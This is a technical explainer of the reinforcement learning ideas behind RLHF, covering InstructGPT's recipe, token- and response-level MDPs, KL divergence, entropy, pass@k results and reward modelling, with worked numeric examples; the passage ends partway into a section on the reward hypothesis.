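# The reinforcement learning concepts behind reinforcement learning from human feedback

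## What RLHF does and where reinforcement learning enters it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a single score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

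The practice phase is the reinforcement learning part of RLHF. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the simple example of a thermostat that switches a heater on or off, with a target of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, it settles on heating the room when the room is cold, because that earns more reward.

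A programmer can write the thermostat's reward in one line. Nobody can do that for a helpful answer or a good poem, but most people can pick the better of two poems, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 1* of the accompanying course. RLHF uses such judgments to train a model when the reward is too hard to specify by hand. The idea predates its use in chatbots. In 2008, Knox and Stone had people score a program's actions directly. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models.

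### Language models, tokens and softmax

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If token i has raw score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

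where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and the vocabulary holds only "blue", "clear" and "falling", with raw scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding the same amount to all three scores would leave the probabilities as they are. Raising the score of "clear" alone would lift its probability and push the other two down, since the total must stay at 1. Every training method for language models works through this seesaw.

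The program writes by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a two-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 has probability 0.3.

A model first acquires its raw scores in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more by Lambert's count. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list on a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms in office,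 then stops. Both models have the knowledge, but the base model has learned what text tends to come next, which differs from what a person asking a question wants.

### The three steps

InstructGPT established the standard recipe for RLHF. OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to provide the human input and worked in three steps.

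**Fine-tuning on example responses.** The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on the results. This stage had 12,725 training prompts, of which the contractors had written 11,295 themselves and customers of OpenAI had submitted the rest. The training objective is the one from pretraining, applied to chosen text: for a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training algorithm reduces

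loss = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example. The loss is zero only if the model would reproduce the example with certainty.

**Training a reward model on comparisons.** For each of 33,207 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine responses, mostly written by fine-tuned models from the previous step. Each ranking gave many comparisons, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters, its last layer replaced so that it output one number for a prompt and response instead of a probability for each token. Training pushed that number higher for the preferred response in each pair.

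**Reinforcement learning against the reward model.** This step used 31,144 customer prompts and no human labels. The fine-tuned model wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model's parameters, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model from step one. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses per prompt. The reward model stands in for the forty contractors, who could hardly have graded that many responses during training.

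Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the third step.

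It is harder to say how much of this gain over GPT-3 came from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples had already produced a good part of it. Judges preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model trained only through step one, which is a better measure of what the later steps added. But that figure reflects the combined effect of the comparisons and the reinforcement learning, because no baseline was trained on the same comparisons with a simpler method. The judges also came largely from the group whose preferences had trained the model, although a separate set of labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

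By 2026, RLHF is one of several stages of training that follow pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts this training into three kinds: demonstrations, preferences judged by a learned model, and verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer or running tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents Amazon's eight-stage recipe in full. The recipe's reinforcement learning starts with verifiable rewards for mathematics and code and ends with RLHF, which is used for open-ended quality that no program can check. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

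### A score instead of an answer

A small example makes the difference between the first step and the third exact. Take a prompt x to which the model can give only three responses, A, B and C. The starting model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward is the average score over many tries, each response weighted by how often the model writes it:

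0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities so that this number goes up. The scores themselves stay fixed.

Step one uses supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right answer. If a contractor has written B as the example response, training directly raises the probability of B and lowers the combined probability of A and C by the same amount. It makes no difference that the model would have written A half the time on its own.

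In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies B. The model writes a response, most often A, and receives a score of 1. That score rates the response but doesn't show what the model should have written instead. The training algorithm can't tell whether 1 is a good score until the model happens to write B and receives a 2, or writes C and receives a 0. So the model has to try different responses, and it can learn only about the ones it tries.

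With B at probability 0.3 this is a mild handicap, since ten tries in a row would miss B less than 3% of the time. If B's probability were one in a thousand, the model would write about a thousand responses, on average, before the first B appeared. Fine-tuning on examples comes first partly because it makes good responses likely enough to turn up in sampling. Chang and colleagues describe their fine-tuning stage as building abilities that reinforcement learning then refines. In most of the later stages, they drop prompts that the model never solves, along with those it already solves.

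The model's behaviour also determines what data it gets next, whereas a supervised dataset stays the same however the model changes. Here, if training moves the probabilities to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, half the responses that reach the reward model are now B, up from three in ten. This shift complicates the use of samples collected earlier, because they came from the model before it changed.

A further difficulty is that real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens but receive only one score, at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason ordinary supervised training is not enough: the model must discover which sequences of tokens earn a high reward, and the algorithm must work out which tokens in a long response deserve the credit. The algorithm also cannot directly trace the score back through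 the text to the parameters, as it traces the loss in step one. A sampled token is either "blue" or "clear", with nothing in between, so a small change in the parameters cannot produce a correspondingly small change in the text.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Training changes the whole distribution over responses, and RLHF needs a measure of the size of that change, because its penalty for drift depends on one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a current model π and a reference model π_ref, which in RLHF is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, the definition is

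KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The calculation divides the new probability of each response y by its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by the new probabilities. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The example below shows the calculation for a change in probabilities from 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.25.

| Response | Score | Starting probability | New probability | Contribution to KL |
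|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.173 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = +0.255 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.2) = +0.056 |

The contributions add up to about 0.138 nats, and the expected reward has risen from 1.1 to 1.25. This is not an especially good change, since C, the worst response, has also become more likely, but the increase in B's probability more than makes up for that.

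A single response can contribute a negative amount, as A does here, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. People often call KL divergence "KL distance", though Lambert notes that it is not a true metric. One reason is that it depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping the old and new models here gives about 0.149 nats.

Turning the example into a training method raises four more questions, which the main concepts of reinforcement learning answer. The first is what chooses among A, B and C. This is the policy, which in RLHF is the language model itself. The second is what is scored and where the score comes from, which the concept of reward covers. The third is how good an unfinished position is, such as a half-written response that has no score yet. A value function estimates this. The fourth is how to change the parameters,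 given a batch of scored responses, so that the expected reward rises. The policy gradient gives the direction of that change.

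## States, actions and policies: writing text as a decision problem

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so to define one exactly, we first need to specify which actions are available and when each choice occurs. Reinforcement learning does this with the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a task in which each action affects the situation that comes next.

An MDP has five parts, which Lambert's thermostat example illustrates. A *state* s is the situation at one moment, here the room's temperature. An *action* a is a choice open to the agent, here turning the heater on or off. The *transition* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. With the heater on, a room at 66°F will probably be at 67°F a few minutes later, but it may not be if somebody opens a window. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for the step,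 such as 1 whenever the room is close to 70°F. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A designer can usually meet this condition by including enough information in the state. Lambert's *Training Overview* describes CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Its state has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. Without the two speeds, the same state would cover a pole that is falling over and one that is swinging back up, and the agent would need the history to tell them apart.

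An *episode* is one run from start to end. The *return* from step t is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

If three steps earn rewards of 0, 0 and 2, the return from the start is 2 with a discount factor of γ = 1, and 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 with γ = 0.9. The agent aims to maximize the expected return, which is an average over the randomness in its own choices and in the transitions.

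### Tokens as actions, or whole responses

The most literal way to fit text into this framework is to treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the transition appends the new token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also treats the end-of-sequence token as an action. Its reward is the score for the response, and it leads to a final state with no further reward. The reward for every earlier token is 0.

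Yang and colleagues point out that appending a token has only one possible outcome, so all the randomness in this process comes from the policy. The Markov condition also holds, because the state contains the whole history.

Suppose the prompt in the running example is "My printer has stopped working", and each response has two tokens before the end-of-sequence token. A is "Try again", B is "Try restarting" and C is "Give up". The model starts with "Try" with probability 0.8 and "Give" with probability 0.2. After "Try" it writes "again" with probability 0.625 and "restarting" with probability 0.375. After "Give" it always writes "up". Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, as before.

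The alternative is to count the whole response as one action. The state is then just the prompt, and the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) calls the two formulations the token-level MDP and the response-level MDP. A one-step problem like this is a *contextual bandit*, a term that comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The player sees a context (the prompt), pulls one of many levers (the responses) and collects a payout (the score), and then the game starts again.

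| Part | One token per action | One response per action |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The whole response |
| Transition | Append the token | None, the episode is over |
| Reward | 0 until the end, then the score | The score |
| Policy | Probabilities over the vocabulary | Probabilities over all possible responses |

Both descriptions give every response the same probability and the same total reward, so they agree on which policy is best. They differ in how many options each decision has. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 500-token response is either 500 decisions, each with 50,000 options, or one decision with roughly 10²³⁴⁹ options. No program could list that many responses, but it doesn't have to, because under either description it samples a response one token at a time.

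The token-level view lets a method treat parts of a response differently. In response C the mistake is "Give", since "up" was the only token that could follow. A token-level method can penalize "Give" without penalizing "up". It can also use rewards given partway through a response, such as marks for single steps of a calculation. However, it needs an estimate of how good a half-written response is, which usually means training a second large network, the critic.

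The response-level view needs no such estimate, and it matches what the human labellers did, since they judged whole texts. In a long response, however, one bad sentence lowers the score for all the other tokens too.

RLHF software mixes the token-level and response-level views. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives PPO with a critic as the standard example of the token-level view, in which each token gets its own advantage, a measure of how much better it was than the average choice at that point. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) use the response-level view. They sample several responses to the same prompt, compare each one's score with the scores of the group, and give every token in a response the same advantage. Lambert compares the two views on a pair of four-token responses that score 3 and 1. In the response-level version, every token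 of the better response gets +1 and every token of the worse one gets −1. In the token-level version, the tokens of the better response might get 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

A single algorithm can treat text partly as a series of tokens and partly as a whole response. Many GRPO implementations give every token in a response the same advantage but calculate the penalty for drifting from the reference model token by token. PPO pairs a critic that works on tokens with a reward model trained only to compare whole responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe this mismatch as a central contradiction in classical RLHF.

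### Why RLHF does not discount

Almost all RLHF software sets the discount factor γ to 1, because even a mild discount would shrink the reward too much over a long response. At γ = 0.99, a reward at token 500 counts for only 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.0066, of its value at the first token. The score would then barely affect the opening of the response, where the model commits to an approach.

Discounting would also favour short responses regardless of quality. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-token response with a score of 1 would be worth 0.37 at the first token, while a 500-token response with a score of 50 would be worth 0.33.

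Some tasks need a discount to keep returns finite because they may never end. If a thermostat runs forever and earns 1 at every step, its undiscounted return is infinite, but so is the return of a thermostat that is right only half the time, so the two can't be compared. At γ = 0.99, the first thermostat's return is 100, and policies can be compared. A response always ends, if only because it reaches the maximum length, so its return is finite without a discount. Lambert adds that the score rates the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to count some of its tokens less than others.

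### Conversations and tools

The one-action view fits a single prompt and response exactly, but it fits a conversation badly because the transition to the user's next message depends on the user's behavior as well as the response. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note this dependence on the user in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, and they leave dialogue out of their experiments to keep the analysis exact.

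The choice of view affects what the model learns. Suppose the model answers the printer complaint by asking, "Which model is it?" A reward model that scores only this response might give it 0.5, less than the 1 for "Try again". If the user's reply lets the model give a second response worth 3, the return over both turns is 3.5. Training that scores each response in isolation teaches the model not to ask. To learn the value of the question, the algorithm has to treat the conversation as an episode of several steps, in which each response is an action and each user message is part of a transition.

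*ArCHer* (2024), a method for training agents over many turns, starts from this kind of MDP, in which each utterance is one action. It also constructs an equivalent MDP in which each token is an action, the episode covers the whole conversation, and a reward comes at the end of each utterance. A policy has the same expected return in both versions, so the actions can be either tokens or longer units. In both cases, the episode must be allowed to continue past the first response.

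An agent that calls tools may search the web, read the results, and write and run code before answering. The search results and error messages enter the state, but the policy did not choose them, and the same query may return different pages tomorrow. A command can also change something that never appears in the text, such as a file on a disk. The text so far then no longer fully describes the state, and the Markov condition fails.

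We can still treat the whole run as one action with an uncertain reward. An algorithm does this in effect when it gives the final score to every token the agent wrote. This approach becomes cruder as runs get longer. Clay and colleagues estimate that a multi-turn conversation could involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in earlier reinforcement learning successes such as the Go and StarCraft II programs. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for such agents, because tool calls are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

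### What counts as a policy

A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in every state s, and the probabilities in each state add up to 1. In the printer example, the entire policy is 0.8 and 0.2 at the start, 0.625 and 0.375 after "Try", and 1 after "Give".

People often use "the model" to mean the policy or several things around it. The *agent* is the wider system that acts and learns, including the policy, any tools and memory, and the algorithm that updates the policy. The network's *weights* are the numbers used to calculate the policy. Different sets of weights can produce the same policy, for example if one set's raw scores are all higher than the other's by the same amount. A *plan* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as "write 'Try', then 'restarting'". If chance produces "Give" first, the plan no longer applies, but the policy still has probabilities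 for what comes next.

A policy can be deterministic or stochastic. Lambert's trained thermostat is deterministic because it switches the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and 0 otherwise. If the score were all that mattered, the best policy for the printer prompt would also be deterministic and always write B. A language model in training has to be stochastic because it learns only about the responses it tries.

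The program that samples the text can make the same network more or less random with a setting called *temperature*. It divides the raw scores by the temperature T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The spread of the resulting probabilities has its own measure, *entropy*:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it is highest when all options are equally likely, at ln 3 = 1.10 nats for three options. For the earlier example, with "blue", "clear" and "falling" at raw scores 2, 1 and 0, the figures are:

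| Temperature | blue | clear | falling | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |

At a temperature close to 0, the program picks the most probable token every time. For the printer prompt, it would write "Try", then "again", so it would never produce B or receive B's higher score.

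Entropies add up along a response. The first token of the printer example has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The second has 0.66 nats if the first was "Try", which happens 80% of the time, and zero otherwise. Weighting the second entropy by 80% gives a total of 1.03 nats, the same as the entropy calculated directly from the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Researchers usually report the average entropy per token over many prompts, which is the definition in *No Free Lunch* (2025). Individual tokens can differ a lot from that average. According to *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), the tokens that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", have consistently higher entropy than the rest.

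### Exploration, exploitation and entropy collapse

An agent exploits what it knows when it always takes the action with the best record so far, and explores when it tries other actions to find out what reward they bring. A language model explores mainly through the randomness of sampling, so its entropy is a rough measure of how much it still explores.

Training tends to reduce that randomness. When a response scores well, the algorithm makes it more likely, so the next batch contains fewer alternatives to compare. In one training run for a search agent, Verma saw the entropy fall steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. By then, the agent had stopped exploring. For comparison, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20 nats, and one with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06 nats.

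Some of this fall in entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model that has found the right answer should become more certain of it. *No Free Lunch* cites a formula by Cui and colleagues, R = −a exp(H) + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls. If the formula held everywhere, every improvement would require a loss of entropy, and progress would stop when entropy reached zero.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether that trade is necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one version, they added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its level before training. Without the bonus, entropy collapsed, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose quickly and then levelled off. With the bonus, entropy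 dipped, then recovered and stayed near its starting level, and accuracy ended up higher.

Entropy was not a reliable guide to performance. Over the course of training, its rank correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. Training on less varied problems generally left the model with lower entropy. These results come from one model trained on mathematics, so the figures may not carry over to RLHF, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a model can improve without losing entropy.

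More entropy is not always better either. Clay and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 3, an open model, with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts. Random rewards reinforce every response about equally. In the version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, entropy jumped after roughly 400 steps, and its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed at the same time.

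### Responses that the starting model almost never gives

If exploration is just sampling, training may only be able to promote responses that the model already gives occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for evidence of this using pass@k, a measure in which a model passes a problem if at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

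The measure separates succeeding more often on a single try from being able to solve more problems given many tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, however, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

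Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on tasks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The reinforcement-trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. In one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

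Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct responses to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one response with valid reasoning. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the result. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly at large k but still did worse than the base model.

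To find out why this happens, Clay and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could measure the starting probability exactly. The task was to produce one film quotation ("life is like a box of chocolates…"). The reward was 1 for the exact words and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
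| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Whether training succeeded depended much more on the quotation's starting probability than on the model's size. The largest model never produced the quotation in training, so it never received a reward to learn from. After Clay and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to raise the quotation's probability in this model to 42.8%, reinforcement learning raised it to 100%.

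They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that measured how closely the response resembled the quotation, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. The effect was even larger on a competition mathematics problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised its success rate to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for each of five steps in the solution raised it to 92.2%.

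This shows that the limit comes partly from the reward, but the partial credit required knowing the solution in advance, and the mathematics result covers a single problem. A version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the answer stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it learned to complete more of the steps. The result is mildly encouraging for RLHF because a reward model gives graded scores, so it can score a bad response above a terrible one.

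Another remedy is to supply the missing responses from outside. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 samples per problem to find problems that a model rarely or never solved. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these problems, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a teacher, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The models learned the new solutions through supervised learning, and reinforcement learning made them reliable. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's responses solved problems that its base model could not.

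### Reinforcement learning in name only?

If training mostly promotes responses that the model already gives, it starts to look like supervised fine-tuning on a selection of the model's own work. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, turn this suspicion into an argument. It concerns GRPO with verifiable rewards, the method that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular, and runs as follows:

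1. In the usual MDP for language models, a state consists only of the prompt and the tokens written so far, so it is a record of the policy's own past actions.
2. Appending a token has one possible outcome, and nothing from outside intervenes before the response is finished.
3. Writing a response is therefore the same as pulling one lever from a very large set, which makes the problem a contextual bandit.
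4. The only reward comes at the end, and GRPO spreads it evenly over the tokens, so that no token's credit depends on what was likely to follow it.
5. If the reward is 1 or 0, each update makes all the tokens of correct responses more likely and all the tokens of incorrect ones less likely.
6. Raising the probability of approved text is what supervised fine-tuning does. The procedure therefore amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, filtered by a checker.

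The derivation drops the penalty for drift and assumes the update is small enough for GRPO's safety limits not to matter. Even then, GRPO differs from Samineni and colleagues' supervised version in giving rare successes more weight. If one response in four is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, while the supervised version uses equal weights.

They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. These are the percentages of test problems solved by two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters:

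| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Supervised, correct and incorrect responses | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| Supervised, correct responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Supervised, incorrect responses only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |

On GSM8K the methods perform similarly, including in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. PPO's critic gives each token separate credit, but PPO did no better than the other methods on those larger models, so token-level credit did not help on this benchmark. The methods differ more on Countdown. With the larger model, GRPO beats the supervised version by 5.5 points and beats training on correct responses alone, the variant closest to ordinary fine-tuning, by almost 18.

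The argument could also explain why responses grow longer during this kind of training, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. If the penalty for a wrong response is 1, each token's share is 0.01 in a response of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 1,000. Lengthening a wrong response therefore reduces the penalty on each token. In the Countdown runs, incorrect responses grew much longer under GRPO and under the supervised version that used incorrect responses, but not when the training used only correct ones.

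Taken alone, the premises about states and transitions would also exclude a maze with fixed walls from reinforcement learning, since the state can be the list of moves so far and each complete route can count as one lever. Yet mazes are a textbook exercise in reinforcement learning, because an algorithm can learn that one particular turn was the mistake. GRPO and its relatives remove this possibility by spreading the reward evenly across the tokens, which PPO with a critic does not do.

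The conclusion also depends on what "supervised" means. Here nobody supplies the right responses, and the model has to find them itself. In the table, pushing the smaller model away from its own wrong responses, with no correct ones to copy, raised its GSM8K score from almost 0% to 55.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples has nothing comparable. A contextual bandit is also the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, so the equivalence could equally show that filtered fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning.

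The argument fits RLHF less well than it fits mathematics problems. A reward model gives scores such as 1, 2 and 0, with no line between correct and incorrect. Response A's score of 1 is just below the average of 1.1, so a method that compares scores with the average will make it slightly less likely, although no checker would have rejected it. The premise that nothing intervenes is also false in conversations and when the model uses tools. Clay and colleagues make the point about conversations, but they accept that a single response with a verifiable reward is a contextual bandit.

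*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) supports Samineni and colleagues with a different kind of evidence. It compares models' parameters before and after training and finds that supervised and reinforcement learning change their structure in essentially the same way. But models with similar structural changes can still differ in ability. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, supervised training on a stronger model's responses extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. If both methods change parameters alike, this difference must come from the text the model learned from.

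For single responses with one final score, many of the tools developed in reinforcement learning for long chains of decisions, such as discounting and separate credit for each step, are of little use.

### The language model as a token-level value function

*From r to Q*, a year older than the argument of Samineni and colleagues, points the other way: a model trained only on judgments of whole responses may still hold information about single tokens. Rafailov and colleagues begin with a known result about the token-level MDP. If training maximises reward minus a penalty of weight β for drift from the reference policy, the best policy has the form

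π*(a | s) = exp[(Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β]

where Q* and V* are value functions: the best achievable return, penalty included, after writing token a in state s, and from state s before that choice. This is a softmax with temperature β. The values Q* stand where a language model has its raw scores, and V* is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So for any language model there is some token-level reward for which it is already the best possible policy. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that this reward need not be well behaved, and nothing guarantees that it resembles what people want.

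They apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same method in the token-level MDP, where the trained model implies a reward for every token:

r(s, a) = β ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

In the printer example, suppose training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and let β be 1. The probability of "Try" has gone from 0.8 to 0.75, so its implied reward is ln(0.75/0.8) = −0.06. The probability of "restarting" after "Try" has gone from 0.375 to 0.667, so its implied reward is +0.58. The two sum to 0.51 before rounding, which equals ln(0.5/0.3), the implied reward for response B as a whole. The positive credit falls on "restarting", the token that distinguishes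 B from A.

Any change in a response's probability splits over its tokens in this way, so the open question is whether the split identifies the tokens that matter. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer and altered it to say $250,000 and to describe the entry-level job as a management position. The implied rewards changed for the incorrect tokens and hardly changed for the others. The evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

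If the model's probabilities contain a value function, searching for a more probable response should find a better one. In a test of this prediction, keeping the five most probable partial responses at each step, instead of one, raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the gain shrank.

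Human comparisons of whole responses cannot fully determine how the reward is split among tokens. For example, adding 0.3 to the reward for "Try" and subtracting 0.3 from the rewards for both "again" and "restarting" leaves the totals for A, B and C unchanged. Infinitely many token-level rewards therefore fit the same judgments equally well, and all of them lead to the same best policy.

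## Reward, and how it is learned from human comparisons

A reward is the number an agent receives for a single step. People also use the word for several related quantities, and the printer example shows how they differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the printer example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The number received at one step | 0 for "Try", 0 for "restarting", 2 when response B ends |
| Return | The sum of the rewards from a given step to the end | 2 from any point in response B |
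| Value | The expected return from a state, under a given policy | 1.1 at the start, 1.375 after "Try", 0 after "Give" |
| Utility | A number that ranks whole outcomes by how much somebody wants them, and gambles by their average | How much the user prefers a conversation that ends with a working printer |
| Designer's goal | What the designer wants to happen | A working printer |

Values change with the policy even though the rewards stay fixed. If the model learned to always write "restarting" after "Try", the value after "Try" would rise from 1.375 to 2. Utility reflects a person's preferences, and it exists whether or not anyone turns it into a signal for a machine.

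The reward is distinct from the designer's goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent that maximises reward, and writes a reward function to get him to do it. The reward is only her way of conveying the task, and she may choose it badly. In RLHF, for example, a user who asks for help with a printer wants it to work, but the reward model scores the text of the reply without any information about whether the printer works.

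### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). RLHF relies on something close to this, since it assumes that responses have scores whose average the model should maximise.

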